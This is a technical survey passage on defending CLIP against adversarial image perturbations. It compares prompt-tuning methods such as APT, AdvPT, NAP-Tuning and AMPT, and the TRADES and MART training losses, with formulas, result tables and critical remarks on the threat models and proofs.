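CLIP's text encoder works on vectors, not words. A lookup table turns each word of the prompt into a vector of 512 numbers, so "a photo of a dog" enters the encoder as a short sequence of vectors. These vectors don't have to match real words. APT keeps the vector for the class name, $c_k$, and puts $M$ trainable context vectors in front of it:

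$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_k]$$

Li and colleagues use 16 context vectors by default, a total of 8,192 trainable parameters. Moving the class name to the front or middle of the sequence made no significant difference.

The context vectors can be shared across classes or learned separately for each class. Shared vectors precede every class name, so a user can later attach them to a new class. Per-class vectors give the prompt more freedom to fit the data, but the number of parameters grows with the number of classes, to about 8.2 million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

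### One training step

For each mini-batch of 32 images, the program does the following:

1. Join the current context vectors to each class name and run the resulting prompts through the text encoder. This gives one text embedding per class.
2. Start from a random perturbation of each image and take three PGD steps of size $2\epsilon/3$ to raise the cross-entropy under those text embeddings.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the perturbed images and backpropagate it through the text encoder to the context vectors.
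4. Move the context vectors a short way against the gradient, $v \leftarrow v - \eta\nabla_v L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Leave everything else unchanged.

Anyone who implements step 2 from the paper should know that the printed pseudo-code swaps min and max wherever it clips a value. It has

$$x' = \min(0, \max(x+\delta, 1)), \qquad \delta = \min\big(-\epsilon, \max(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \epsilon)\big)$$

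Since $\max(x+\delta, 1)$ is at least 1, the first expression is always 0. The second is always $-\epsilon$. A program that followed these lines would train on entirely black images, so the published results can't have come from them. The correct form is

$$x' = \max(0, \min(x+\delta, 1)), \qquad \delta = \max\big(-\epsilon, \min(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \epsilon)\big)$$

### Which prompt the training attack uses

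The attack needs text embeddings to compute its loss, so the defender has to choose a prompt for the attack to use during training. Li and colleagues compared three choices. A fixed attack always uses "a photo of a" followed by the class name. A current-prompt attack uses the context vectors from that training step, as in the procedure above. A joint attack starts from the current prompt and changes both its vectors and the image.

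The figures below are clean and robust accuracy, averaged over eleven datasets, with 16 training images per class and a budget of 4/255. The test attack is 100 steps of PGD using the trained prompt.

| Prompt used by the training attack | Shared context | Per-class context |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 44.4% / 12.3% | 43.5% / 11.1% |
| Current | 51.1% / 20.2% | 54.2% / 20.7% |
| Joint, text step 0.1 | 53.3% / 18.0% | 55.1% / 19.4% |
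| Joint, text step 0.001 | 51.6% / 20.3% | 54.2% / 20.7% |

The fixed attack takes little compute because the encoders and the attack text do not change during training. The program can perturb each image once, store the resulting embedding and reuse it in every epoch without running the image encoder again.

Training the prompt against a fixed attack is a weak defense because the stored perturbations are the worst ones for "a photo of a", but not for the prompt as it changes. The context vectors learn to classify the stored embeddings, but an attacker who knows the trained prompt will look for different perturbations. Hand-written prompts score 33.0% on clean images and 10.3% under attack. Training against the fixed attack raised clean accuracy by 11.4 points but accuracy under attack by only 2.0.

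Perturbing the text as well brings almost no benefit. Li and colleagues set no budget for the text perturbation, so only the step size and number of steps limit it. Large text steps traded robustness for clean accuracy, and very small ones gave nearly the same result as leaving the current prompt unperturbed. The joint attack also adds a forward and a backward pass through the text encoder at every attack step. Li and colleagues therefore use the unperturbed current prompt by default.

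### The cost of an update

Computing the perturbations with $K$ attack steps takes $K$ forward and backward passes through the image encoder. Updating the prompt then takes one forward pass through each encoder and one backward pass through the text encoder.

Prompt tuning with APT mainly saves storage compared with adversarial fine-tuning, though Li and colleagues present it as an efficient alternative. Fine-tuning the image encoder takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes, and APT avoids only the last backward pass. APT also has to rerun the text encoder after every update, with one prompt for each class, whereas TeCoA computes its text embeddings once. APT does need less memory for gradients and optimiser state, and a separate prompt for each task takes only a few thousand numbers to store.

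### Results on eleven datasets

Li and colleagues compared APT with hand-written prompts and with two other ways of adapting a frozen encoder. Adversarial visual prompting (AVP) learns a pattern of pixels and adds it around the border of every image. Partial adversarial fine-tuning (PAFT) discards the text encoder and trains a linear layer on the image encoder. All methods use the same ViT-B/32, and the figures are again clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255.

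| Training images per class | Hand-written prompts | AVP | PAFT | APT, shared context | APT, per-class context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% / 10.3% | 32.2% / 10.5% | 19.2% / 8.5% | 33.1% / 11.4% | 28.1% / 8.1% |
| 4 | 33.0% / 10.3% | 32.4% / 10.8% | 32.4% / 13.9% | 41.8% / 15.2% | 41.9% / 14.4% |
| 16 | 33.0% / 10.3% | 32.7% / 11.3% | 51.5% / 22.9% | 51.1% / 20.2% | 54.2% / 20.7% |
| All data | 33.0% / 10.3% | 34.4% / 13.1% | 54.9% / 27.5% | 54.9% / 24.8% | 59.4% / 27.0% |

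"All data" means 100 images per class for ImageNet, because the full set was too expensive.

When trained on all the data, a per-class context raised clean accuracy by 26.4 points and robust accuracy by 16.7 over hand-written prompts. It did worse than hand-written prompts on both measures when trained on one image per class, probably because it has too many parameters for so few images. A shared context is safer with so little data, although it gained only about one point of robust accuracy.

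PAFT trains a linear layer, which has one vector per class to compare with the image embedding. A trained prompt also becomes one vector per class once the text encoder has processed it, but APT's vectors must be ones the text encoder can produce from a class name. This restriction helps when data are scarce. With plenty of data, PAFT was half a point more robust than the per-class prompt but 4.5 points less accurate on clean images.

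Part of APT's gain over hand-written prompts comes from training the prompt on the dataset, since any prompt trained this way will suit the dataset better than "a photo of a". Li and colleagues therefore also trained a shared context on clean images, with 16 per class, and compared it with APT on each dataset. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet, 11.2 on Flowers102 and 16.8 on EuroSAT. Averaged over the eleven datasets, it raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8. So about seven of the ten points of robustness that APT gained over hand-written prompts in this setting came from the adversarial images, and the other three from fitting the prompt to the task. On three datasets (aircraft, food and cars), clean accuracy fell by more than robust accuracy rose.

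Adding context vectors improved accuracy when all classes shared the same context, but not when each class had its own. With 16 images per class, a single shared vector (512 trainable parameters) reached 43.6% clean and 16.8% robust accuracy, while sixteen reached 51.1% and 20.2%. The per-class context stayed close to 54% and 21% regardless of the number of vectors, since even one vector per class gives more parameters than sixteen shared vectors on most of these datasets.

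It is unclear what the vectors mean. Li and colleagues looked up the nearest real word to each, and for the single-vector prompts they got "wannabe" for flowers and "strategic" for aircraft. They warn that the nearest word may not describe a vector accurately, because there is no accepted threshold for how close a word has to be. Some of the nearest vocabulary entries are non-Latin characters rather than readable words.

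### Classes the prompt has not seen

A linear layer or a per-class context cannot be used for a class that was not in the training data. To test whether a shared context transfers, Li and colleagues trained one on ImageNet and used it on the other ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 32.5% on clean images and 12.1% under attack at 4/255, compared with 32.3% and 10.3% for hand-written prompts.

This gain of 1.8 points is small compared with the 14.5 points gained by training a shared context on each dataset, and it is uneven. Robust accuracy rose from 14.3% to 21.9% on pets, but by an average of only about 1.2 points on the other nine datasets. The transferred prompt also lowered clean accuracy on flowers.

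The prompt generalized better when the style of the images changed but the classes stayed the same. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, it reached 18.4% clean accuracy and 8.0% robust accuracy, against 17.4% and 7.2% for hand-written prompts. PAFT was the most robust method on ImageNet's own test images but fell to 10.0% and 5.1% on the drawings.

Longer training may make robustness transfer less well to unseen classes. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, split the classes of Caltech101 in half and ran adversarial prompt tuning on one half. The robust loss stayed stable on test images of the training classes but kept rising on the unseen classes. The gap between robust and clean loss also widened on the unseen classes, so the prompt was losing robustness there and not just general accuracy. This differs from ordinary robust overfitting,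 in which the robust loss rises on new images of the training classes.

Chen and colleagues blame shortcuts, features that separate the training classes under attack but are uninformative for other classes. In their two-dimensional example, the training classes are centred at $(1.5, 3)$ and $(-1.5, -3)$, so the second coordinate separates them by twice as much as the first. An adversarially trained classifier relies mainly on the second coordinate. In the test data, the centres are $(1.5, -3)$ and $(-1.5, 3)$, so the second coordinate indicates the wrong class and robust accuracy is zero.

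Their method, ADAPT, trains decoy prompts alongside the real one. A decoy has to classify the adversarial images correctly while its text embeddings stay dissimilar from those of hand-written prompts, which should push it towards shortcuts. If $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{d}$ are the text embeddings of the real prompt and the decoy, each averaged over all classes, the real prompt's loss includes the penalty

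$$\cos^2(\bar{t}, \bar{d})$$

The penalty is zero when the two averages are perpendicular. The defender discards the decoys after training, so ADAPT needs no more computation than APT at inference. Chen and colleagues report that ADAPT substantially improves robustness on unseen classes.

The explanation is less certain than the observation, because the toy data are built to reverse the shortcut and real unseen classes may not reverse it. The penalty also constrains a part of the text embeddings, $\bar{t}$, that has no direct effect on predictions. If the text embedding of class $k$ is $\bar{t} + d_k$, with all embeddings at unit length, then its similarity to an image embedding $f$ is $f\cdot\bar{t} + f\cdot d_k$. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The penalty can still work indirectly, because the same context vectors determine both $\bar{t}$ and $d_k$.

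### Why the encoder has to be robust already

All of Li and colleagues' main results start from an image encoder that TeCoA had already made robust. This is APT's most serious limitation.

Training a text prompt changes the class vectors but not how the frozen encoder embeds a perturbed image. Suppose an attacker can perturb a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat so that both get the same embedding. Every text prompt then gives the two images the same label, and at least one label is wrong. Prompt tuning can help only to the extent that the frozen encoder separates perturbed images of different classes.

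In their supplement, Li and colleagues report that APT on an ordinary CLIP encoder either failed to beat hand-written prompts or collapsed during training. They give no accuracies for these runs, only figures from earlier work on AVP, which raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 0 to 16.7% but cut its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 27.7%.

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) report the missing numbers in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, which includes APT as a baseline. Their encoder appears to be ordinary CLIP, since with hand-written prompts it scores only 4.3% under attack. The table compares their results with those of Li and colleagues. Both used the same architecture and eleven datasets, with 16 images per class and 100 steps of PGD at 1/255.

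| Image encoder | Prompt | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | Hand-written | 61.9% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary CLIP | APT | 60.7% | 6.4% |
| TeCoA | Hand-written | 45.2% | 32.1% |
| TeCoA | APT, shared context | 66.5% | 49.0% |

APT added 16.9 points of robustness to the TeCoA encoder and 2.1 to the ordinary one. The comparison isn't exact, because Jia and colleagues trained for only ten epochs, while Li and colleagues usually trained for 200. But the difference between the two gains is too large for training length to be a likely explanation, and it agrees with what Li and colleagues saw.

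APT's clean accuracy can also collapse. In one of Jia and colleagues' experiments, APT trained on 16 images per ImageNet class reached 52.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet. In another, which trained for five epochs instead of ten, it reached 12.2%.

Prompt tuning is therefore better treated as a second stage. The defender first hardens the encoder, or downloads a hardened one, and then fits a prompt to each task. On a TeCoA encoder, the second stage recovers much of the clean accuracy lost during fine-tuning on ImageNet.

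### AdvPT: stored embeddings and an unsuspecting attacker

*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. It reports large gains from applying its method, AdvPT, to ordinary CLIP.

AdvPT first perturbs every training image with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The attack uses no text or labels and is designed only to move each image's embedding away from its original position. AdvPT stores the resulting embeddings in a bank, discards the image encoder, and trains 32 shared context vectors to classify the stored embeddings. This method is close to APT's fixed attack, with the same saving in computation.

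In tests with a ViT-B/16 on eight datasets, average robust accuracy under the same kind of attack at 16/255 was 13.6% with hand-written prompts and 37.0% with AdvPT. Average clean accuracy was also higher with AdvPT, at 77.0% compared with 66.8%.

These figures depend on the threat model. The attacker knows the weights of both encoders but has no "knowledge of prompt tuning", so the attack is not optimized against the defender's prompt. The test perturbations also come from the same procedure as the stored ones, and the context vectors have learned where that procedure moves image embeddings. The attack is also weak, leaving undefended CLIP with 13.6% accuracy at 16/255, whereas Xing and colleagues' attack left it with 0.05% at 1/255.

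*NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, calls the earlier threat model "restricted" and gives the attacker the trained prompt. At a budget of 1/255, AdvPT then classified 4.4% of images correctly under PGD and 0.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 6.0% and 0.0% for undefended CLIP. AdvPT therefore gave no meaningful protection in this test. It is still a good way to tune a prompt for clean images, where its accuracy was 73.9%, against 65.3% for undefended CLIP.

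AdvPT and APT on ordinary CLIP thus both work only while the attacker doesn't know the prompt. Relying on a secret prompt violates Kerckhoffs' principle, and a prompt is easy to leak or copy.

### Trainable parts in the image encoder

Since a text prompt can't change a perturbed image's embedding, many later methods also add trainable vectors to the image encoder while keeping its original weights frozen. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patch vectors, and a vector added to that sequence affects how the encoder processes the others. AdvMaPLe, one of the baselines in Jia and colleagues' comparison, computes such vectors from the text context and trains them adversarially. On ordinary CLIP, it reached 64.2% clean accuracy and 33.0% robust accuracy, compared with 60.7% and 6.4% for APT. Both methods use the same original weights, so most of the difference comes from access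 to the image encoder's computation.

**ER-APT.** Jia and colleagues' own method trains vectors in both encoders and changes the attack. They argue that PGD follows a single path and can miss the worst perturbations. ER-APT keeps a population of nine perturbations for each image and does the following at every attack step:

1. Move each perturbation by one signed gradient step and project it back to the budget.
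2. Keep the three with the highest loss.
3. Make three more by adding random noise of up to a tenth of the budget to those survivors.
4. Make another three by mixing random pairs of survivors, $\lambda\delta_a + (1-\lambda)\delta_b$, with $\lambda$ drawn between 0 and 1.

After the last step, the defender trains on the three best perturbations rather than one. ER-APT also adjusts the weights of its clean and robust losses during training, giving less weight to whichever is falling faster.

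The main baseline was FAP, an earlier method that also trains prompts in both encoders. With 16 images per class, ER-APT beat FAP by 1.3 points on clean images and 1.6 under PGD. The gain was larger on classes left out of training, where robust accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.3% and clean accuracy from 49.6% to 53.9%. ER-APT took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long to train. Both attacks used the same number of steps, but ER-APT's population of nine requires nine gradients per step, compared with one for PGD. PGD with several restarts would be a fairer baseline and would show whether the gain comes from the mixing and mutation or only from the extra search.

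The theory offered for ER-APT is flawed. Jia and colleagues claim that standard adversarial training guarantees robustness only at isolated worst points, but a bound on the highest loss in the budget also bounds the loss everywhere else in it. In their theorem, they assume that the average loss over the population is at most $\gamma$ and then treat each member's loss as at most $\gamma$, which doesn't follow. The practical case for the method is that two-step PGD maximises the loss poorly and a better search helps.

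Jia and colleagues' AutoAttack results also need caution. They report an average of 40.7% for ER-APT and 37.5% for FAP at 1/255, but FAP scored only 12.7% in NAP-Tuning's tests with the same architecture, budget and datasets. Their tables also show FAP scoring 22.9% on ImageNet under PGD and 41.9% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

In **NAP-Tuning**, Zhang, Wang and colleagues go further and insert small two-layer networks at each layer of both encoders. Each network adds a correction to the vectors passing through, $z + R(z)$, and training should make this correction undo the distortion caused by a perturbation. The loss initially uses mostly clean images and shifts towards adversarial ones as training continues.

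On a ViT-B/16, NAP-Tuning scored 73.5% on clean images and 48.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 68.5% and 16.1% for FAP. The clean score is an average, and the change from undefended CLIP varied widely by dataset. Clean accuracy rose from 48.3% to 83.0% on EuroSAT but fell from 66.7% to 57.6% on ImageNet and from 85.8% to 60.6% on food.

NAP-Tuning adds new layers inside the image encoder, so it is hardly prompt tuning any more, and it takes nearly as long as fine-tuning. On the pets dataset, training took 34 minutes for AdvPT, 99 for NAP-Tuning and 123 for fine-tuning with TeCoA. Most of that time is spent attacking the images, which AdvPT does only once.

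### Several prompts, or a different one for each image

A single prompt has to work for every image. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding parameters, making the prompt longer and training several short prompts. On five datasets, two prompts of 16 vectors were 3.9 points more robust than one prompt of 32, and four prompts of 16 were 4.3 points more robust than one of 64. Clean accuracy was also higher, by 4.6 and 6.4 points respectively.

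Their method, AMPT, combines the prompts with a small network called a router. The router reads the embedding of the incoming image and gives each prompt $t^j$ a weight $w_j(x)$, with the weights adding up to one. CLIP then compares the image with the weighted text embedding

$$\sum_{j} w_j(x)\, g(t_k^{\,j})$$

for each class $k$. The attacker knows the prompts and the router and attacks through both.

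Training on all the data with a shared context gave these averages over eleven datasets:

| Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 33.1% | 10.4% |
| AdvPT | 58.8% | 15.3% |
| APT | 54.9% | 23.7% |
| AMPT | 56.6% | 25.9% |

The scores for hand-written prompts nearly match those of Li and colleagues at 4/255, so the image encoder was evidently a TeCoA one here too. AdvPT gains some robustness on this encoder, but much less than APT, which repeats the pattern seen with the fixed attack prompt. AMPT improves on APT by 2.2 points on average, but by only about one point without EuroSAT, where robust accuracy rose from 24.5% to 37.7%. APT's EuroSAT score in the same table is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so PGD probably wasn't finding the worst perturbations on that dataset.

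The limit on text prompts also applies to the router. Its only input is the embedding from the frozen encoder, so if a dog image and a cat image can be given the same embedding, they get the same weights and the same label.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the two encoders influence each other in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. Their method, CLBP, starts from the text embeddings of "a photo of a" and the class names. One small network turns these into extra vectors for the image encoder. A second network turns the resulting image embedding into a shift of the text context, which gives a prompt specific to that image. This exchange can in principle repeat many times, but the default is one round. CLBP runs the whole process on 32 random variants of the image and averages the predictions, giving more weight to variants whose embeddings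 are more similar to the others.

After training on ImageNet, CLBP scored 66.0% on clean ImageNet images and 58.4% under PGD at 1/255. FAP scored 55.2% and 22.3%. On pets, which it had not trained on, CLBP scored 85.0% on clean images and 81.7% under PGD.

These numbers are remarkable for a frozen encoder, but the attack had only ten steps. Averaging over random variants makes the gradient noisy, so a short attack may miss perturbations that a longer one would find by averaging gradients over many random draws. The prompt-tuning baselines also don't average over variants, so the comparison gives CLBP two advantages.

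Liu and colleagues' measurements also cast doubt on the feedback loop. On DTD, a dataset of textures, the first round raised accuracy from 38.5% to 54.5%, and a second round did not change it. The image embedding moved by less than three millionths of its length over the first round, so the improvement must come almost entirely from the shift in the text. Feedback from the text to the image seems to have very little effect. The extra vectors in the image encoder may still help, but they could apparently be the same for every image.

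### Prompts that adapt at test time

A defender who has no training data for a task can instead adjust the prompt separately for each incoming image, as *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. *TAME* makes several random variants of the image and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then updates the prompts so that the average prediction over these variants becomes more confident and the encoder's internal statistics move closer to reference values from ImageNet. It needs no labels, and like AMPT it mixes several prompts with a router. Wang and colleagues report 54.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ViT-B/16 and 49.1% with a ViT-B/32, averaged over datasets for which they did no training.

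In this threat model, the attacker perturbs the image before the prompt adapts to it. The attacker knows CLIP's weights but doesn't optimise against the adaptation, so the scores may be too high for the same reason as AdvPT's were. An attacker who simulated the adaptation while searching for the perturbation would be a harder test. The method also adds computation for every image, since each prediction requires many passes through the encoder and an update of the prompts.

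## Replacing the loss with TRADES

Standard adversarial training computes its loss only on perturbed images, so accuracy on clean images doesn't appear in the objective. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which replaces this loss with the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for how far an attacker can move the model's predictions. A weight β sets the balance between the two.

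### Clean error plus boundary error

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a classifier can output a single score $f(x)$ and predict its sign. Its robust error is the share of images that it misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. Either the model already gets such an image wrong, or it gets the clean image right and a perturbation carries it across the decision boundary, where $f$ is zero. Zhang and colleagues call the two shares the natural error and the boundary error:

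$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

This is exact and follows from the definitions. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, as measured with twenty steps of PGD.

### The striped example

To show that the two errors can conflict, Zhang and colleagues use inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into stripes of width $\epsilon$ and give neighbouring stripes opposite labels.

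| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The most accurate classifier changes its answer at every edge between stripes, and every input lies within $\epsilon$ of an edge, so an attacker can always change the answer. The constant classifier is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer.

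In this example, moving an input into the next stripe also changes its true label, so the classifier should change its answer. Perturbation budgets for images are meant to rule this out. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) points out that if people can't see the perturbations, a human is a classifier with no trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The paper also reports that on CIFAR-10, the extra error adversarial training causes on clean images shrank as the training set grew.

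They attribute this to limited data, and a linear regression shows how it can happen. Suppose the true weights on two features are $(1, 0)$, the original data constrain neither weight, and training finds the smallest weights that fit, which are $(0, 0)$. Adding the point $(1, 1)$ with its correct value forces the weights to sum to 1, so the smallest solution becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. This improves the first weight but makes the second, which had been correct by luck, wrong. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first, the clean error goes up, even though the new point was correct.

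The striped example therefore proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs.

### The upper bound

Error counts have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with a surrogate loss $\phi$, such as the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$. Their main theorem states that, for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

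Here $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest clean error any classifier can reach, $R_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean images, and $R^*_\phi$ is its lowest possible value. The function $\psi$ depends on the choice of $\phi$, and its inverse converts excess loss into a limit on excess error. The robust error exceeds the best possible clean error by at most a term for clean mistakes plus a term for unstable predictions.

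The second term works because a perturbation that flips the prediction makes $f(x)f(x+\delta)$ zero or negative. The surrogate loss is then at least 1, so every image in the boundary error adds at least 1 to the sum. The logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm here because, with the natural logarithm, its value at zero would be only 0.693 rather than 1.

A second theorem shows that, for any level of excess robust error, there are a data distribution, a classifier and a value of $\lambda$ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal. The bound is therefore tight in the sense that no uniformly smaller bound made from the same quantities can hold for all distributions and classifiers. The theorem doesn't show that the bound is close for a neural network on photographs, or that minimising it gives the most robust classifier.

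Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap between the two sides of the bound, using a network that separates the digits 1 and 3 at a budget of 0.1. The gap was between 0.0059 and 0.0068, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

Training does not minimise the bound exactly, because Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and use $\lambda$ to compensate. Their theorems cover only two classes.

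### The loss and the algorithm

For any number of classes, the TRADES objective on a mini-batch, in the form most people now use, is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's vector of class probabilities and $\beta = 1/\lambda$. For each mini-batch, the program does the following:

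1. Compute the prediction $p(x_i)$ for every clean image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value.
3. Take $K$ signed gradient steps that increase the divergence from $p(x_i)$, projecting back to the budget after each.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean images and add β times the divergence on the perturbed ones.
5. Update $\theta$ to lower the total.

The weight update uses gradients through both the clean and the perturbed images, so TRADES requires about one more forward and backward pass per mini-batch than standard adversarial training with the same $K$.

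The noise in step 2 is necessary because the penalty is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. FARE needs a random start for the same reason. A standard deviation of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, but it is enough to make the gradient nonzero.

The TRADES attack doesn't use the label, so its function in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, accepts labels but does not need them. The function computes the clean prediction once and treats it as a constant. Code in a forum post, *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, recomputes the clean prediction at every attack step, which gives the same target in evaluation mode but wastes a forward pass. Both implementations pass the perturbed prediction to PyTorch's KL function first and the clean one second, which is the order PyTorch expects for $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta))$.

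Because the penalty doesn't need labels, a defender can compute it on unlabelled images too. Raghunathan and colleagues study a related method, robust self-training, which first uses an ordinary model to label the extra images. They prove that the method removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training without the extra images.

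### Cross-entropy or KL in the penalty

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy between the two predictions as the penalty, whereas their released code uses the KL divergence. If $p$ is the clean prediction and $q$ the perturbed one, the two are related by

$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how uncertain the clean prediction is. It doesn't depend on the perturbation, so both versions give the attack the same gradient and the same worst image. But $H(p)$ does depend on the model's weights, so the two versions update the model differently.

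*$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the weight gradient of the penalty into a part that flows through the perturbed prediction and a part that flows through the clean one. The first part is the same in both versions. For a two-class model with clean logit $u$, perturbed logit $v$ and $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the slopes of the penalty with respect to the clean logit are

$$\text{KL: } \; p(1-p)(u-v) \qquad\qquad \text{cross-entropy: } \; -p(1-p)\,v$$

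Suppose the clean logit is $u = 2.0$ and the perturbed logit is $v = 1.7$. The KL slope is +0.03, so training lowers the clean logit towards the perturbed one. The cross-entropy slope is −0.18, so training raises the clean logit and makes the model more confident, and this effect is strong with β at 6.

The cross-entropy version stays closer to the theory. Whenever an attack changes the predicted class, the cross-entropy between the predictions is at least 0.693, so the penalty limits the boundary error. The KL penalty alone does not limit this error, because the class can change while the divergence stays near zero. For example, if an attack moves a prediction from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$, the divergence is only 0.0008.

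The full loss still gives a guarantee with KL, because a prediction that is easy to flip has a high clean loss (0.67 in this example). With β at 6, every image the attacker can fool adds at least 0.62 to the summed loss, compared with 0.693 for standard adversarial training. The guarantee requires the exact inner maximum.

### TRADES on the two-point example

In a label-free attack on the logistic classifier with $w = (2, -1)$ and a budget of 0.1, an attacker can raise or lower either input's logit by up to 0.3.

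| Input | Label | Clean logit | After the TRADES attack | KL divergence | After the standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.0051 | 1.7 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | −1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0112 | 0.4 |

The mean clean loss is 0.436 and the mean divergence is 0.0082, so with $\beta = 6$ the total loss is $0.436 + 6\times 0.0082 \approx 0.485$.

Both attacks choose the same perturbation for the first input but go in opposite directions for the second, which the model already misclassifies. The standard attack pushes the second input's logit further from the correct label, to 0.4. The TRADES attack maximises the change in the prediction regardless of the label, so it moves the logit to −0.2, which gives the correct answer. The divergence at 0.4 would have been 0.0111, almost as high as at −0.2.

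The random start determines the direction PGD moves. If the noise raises the logit, every later step raises it further. For the first input, the search then ends at 2.3, where the divergence is 0.0044 instead of 0.0051. A single run on this classifier misses the higher maximum about half the time, though the difference in divergence is small.

On the second input, the penalty then pushes the perturbed logit up from −0.2, towards the wrong answer, and the clean logit down from 0.1, towards the right one. The two pushes are almost equally strong, at about 0.075 each, so in this linear model they nearly cancel. What remains shrinks both weights, which makes the model less sensitive to any change in the input. Only the clean cross-entropy trains the model towards the correct label.

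Overall, the gradient of the TRADES loss is about $(0.015, 0.046)$. This is close to the $(0.020, 0.052)$ of standard adversarial training.

### MART: treating misclassified images differently

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, studied how much such images matter. They adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network to 87% accuracy on its training images. They then retrained it, treating the 13% it got wrong differently from an equally large set it got right.

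Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced the final robustness, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed reduced it only slightly. Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference. Adding a KL penalty to the loss on the misclassified images improved robustness significantly, and more than adding it for the correctly classified images did. So the loss on the misclassified images seemed to matter more than the strength of the attack.

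Their method, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), goes back to the standard attack, which raises the cross-entropy with the true label. If $x'$ is the perturbed image, the training loss is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the perturbed image. The second lowers the probability of the strongest wrong class. The last is the TRADES penalty multiplied by $1-p_y(x)$, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. (Wang and colleagues write λ for β.)

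In the two-point example, MART's attack moves the second input's logit from 0.1 to 0.4. The cross-entropy and the KL penalty both push the perturbed logit back towards the correct label, whereas in TRADES the penalty pushes it away. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ is 0.525 for the second input and 0.119 for the first, so the second input's divergence gets more than four times as much weight.

Wang and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CW is an attack that uses PGD to maximise a margin between logits.

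| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

The five-point lead over TRADES may be overstated. The clean and PGD figures for TRADES exactly match those Zhang and colleagues published for β = 4, so they may have been taken from that paper rather than from a new run with the same settings. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, MART led under PGD by only 2.2 points at the best checkpoint (58.56% against 56.40%) and by 4.2 at the last. Clean accuracy was about the same.

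Removing the weighting by $1-p_y(x)$ lowered MART's robustness, but so did replacing the first two terms of its loss with ordinary cross-entropy, so the weighting is not the only source of the gain. Using KL in the attack brought no benefit. When Wang and colleagues added 100,000 unlabelled images, MART was more robust than TRADES (61.88% against 59.60%) but less accurate on clean images (86.68% against 88.24%).

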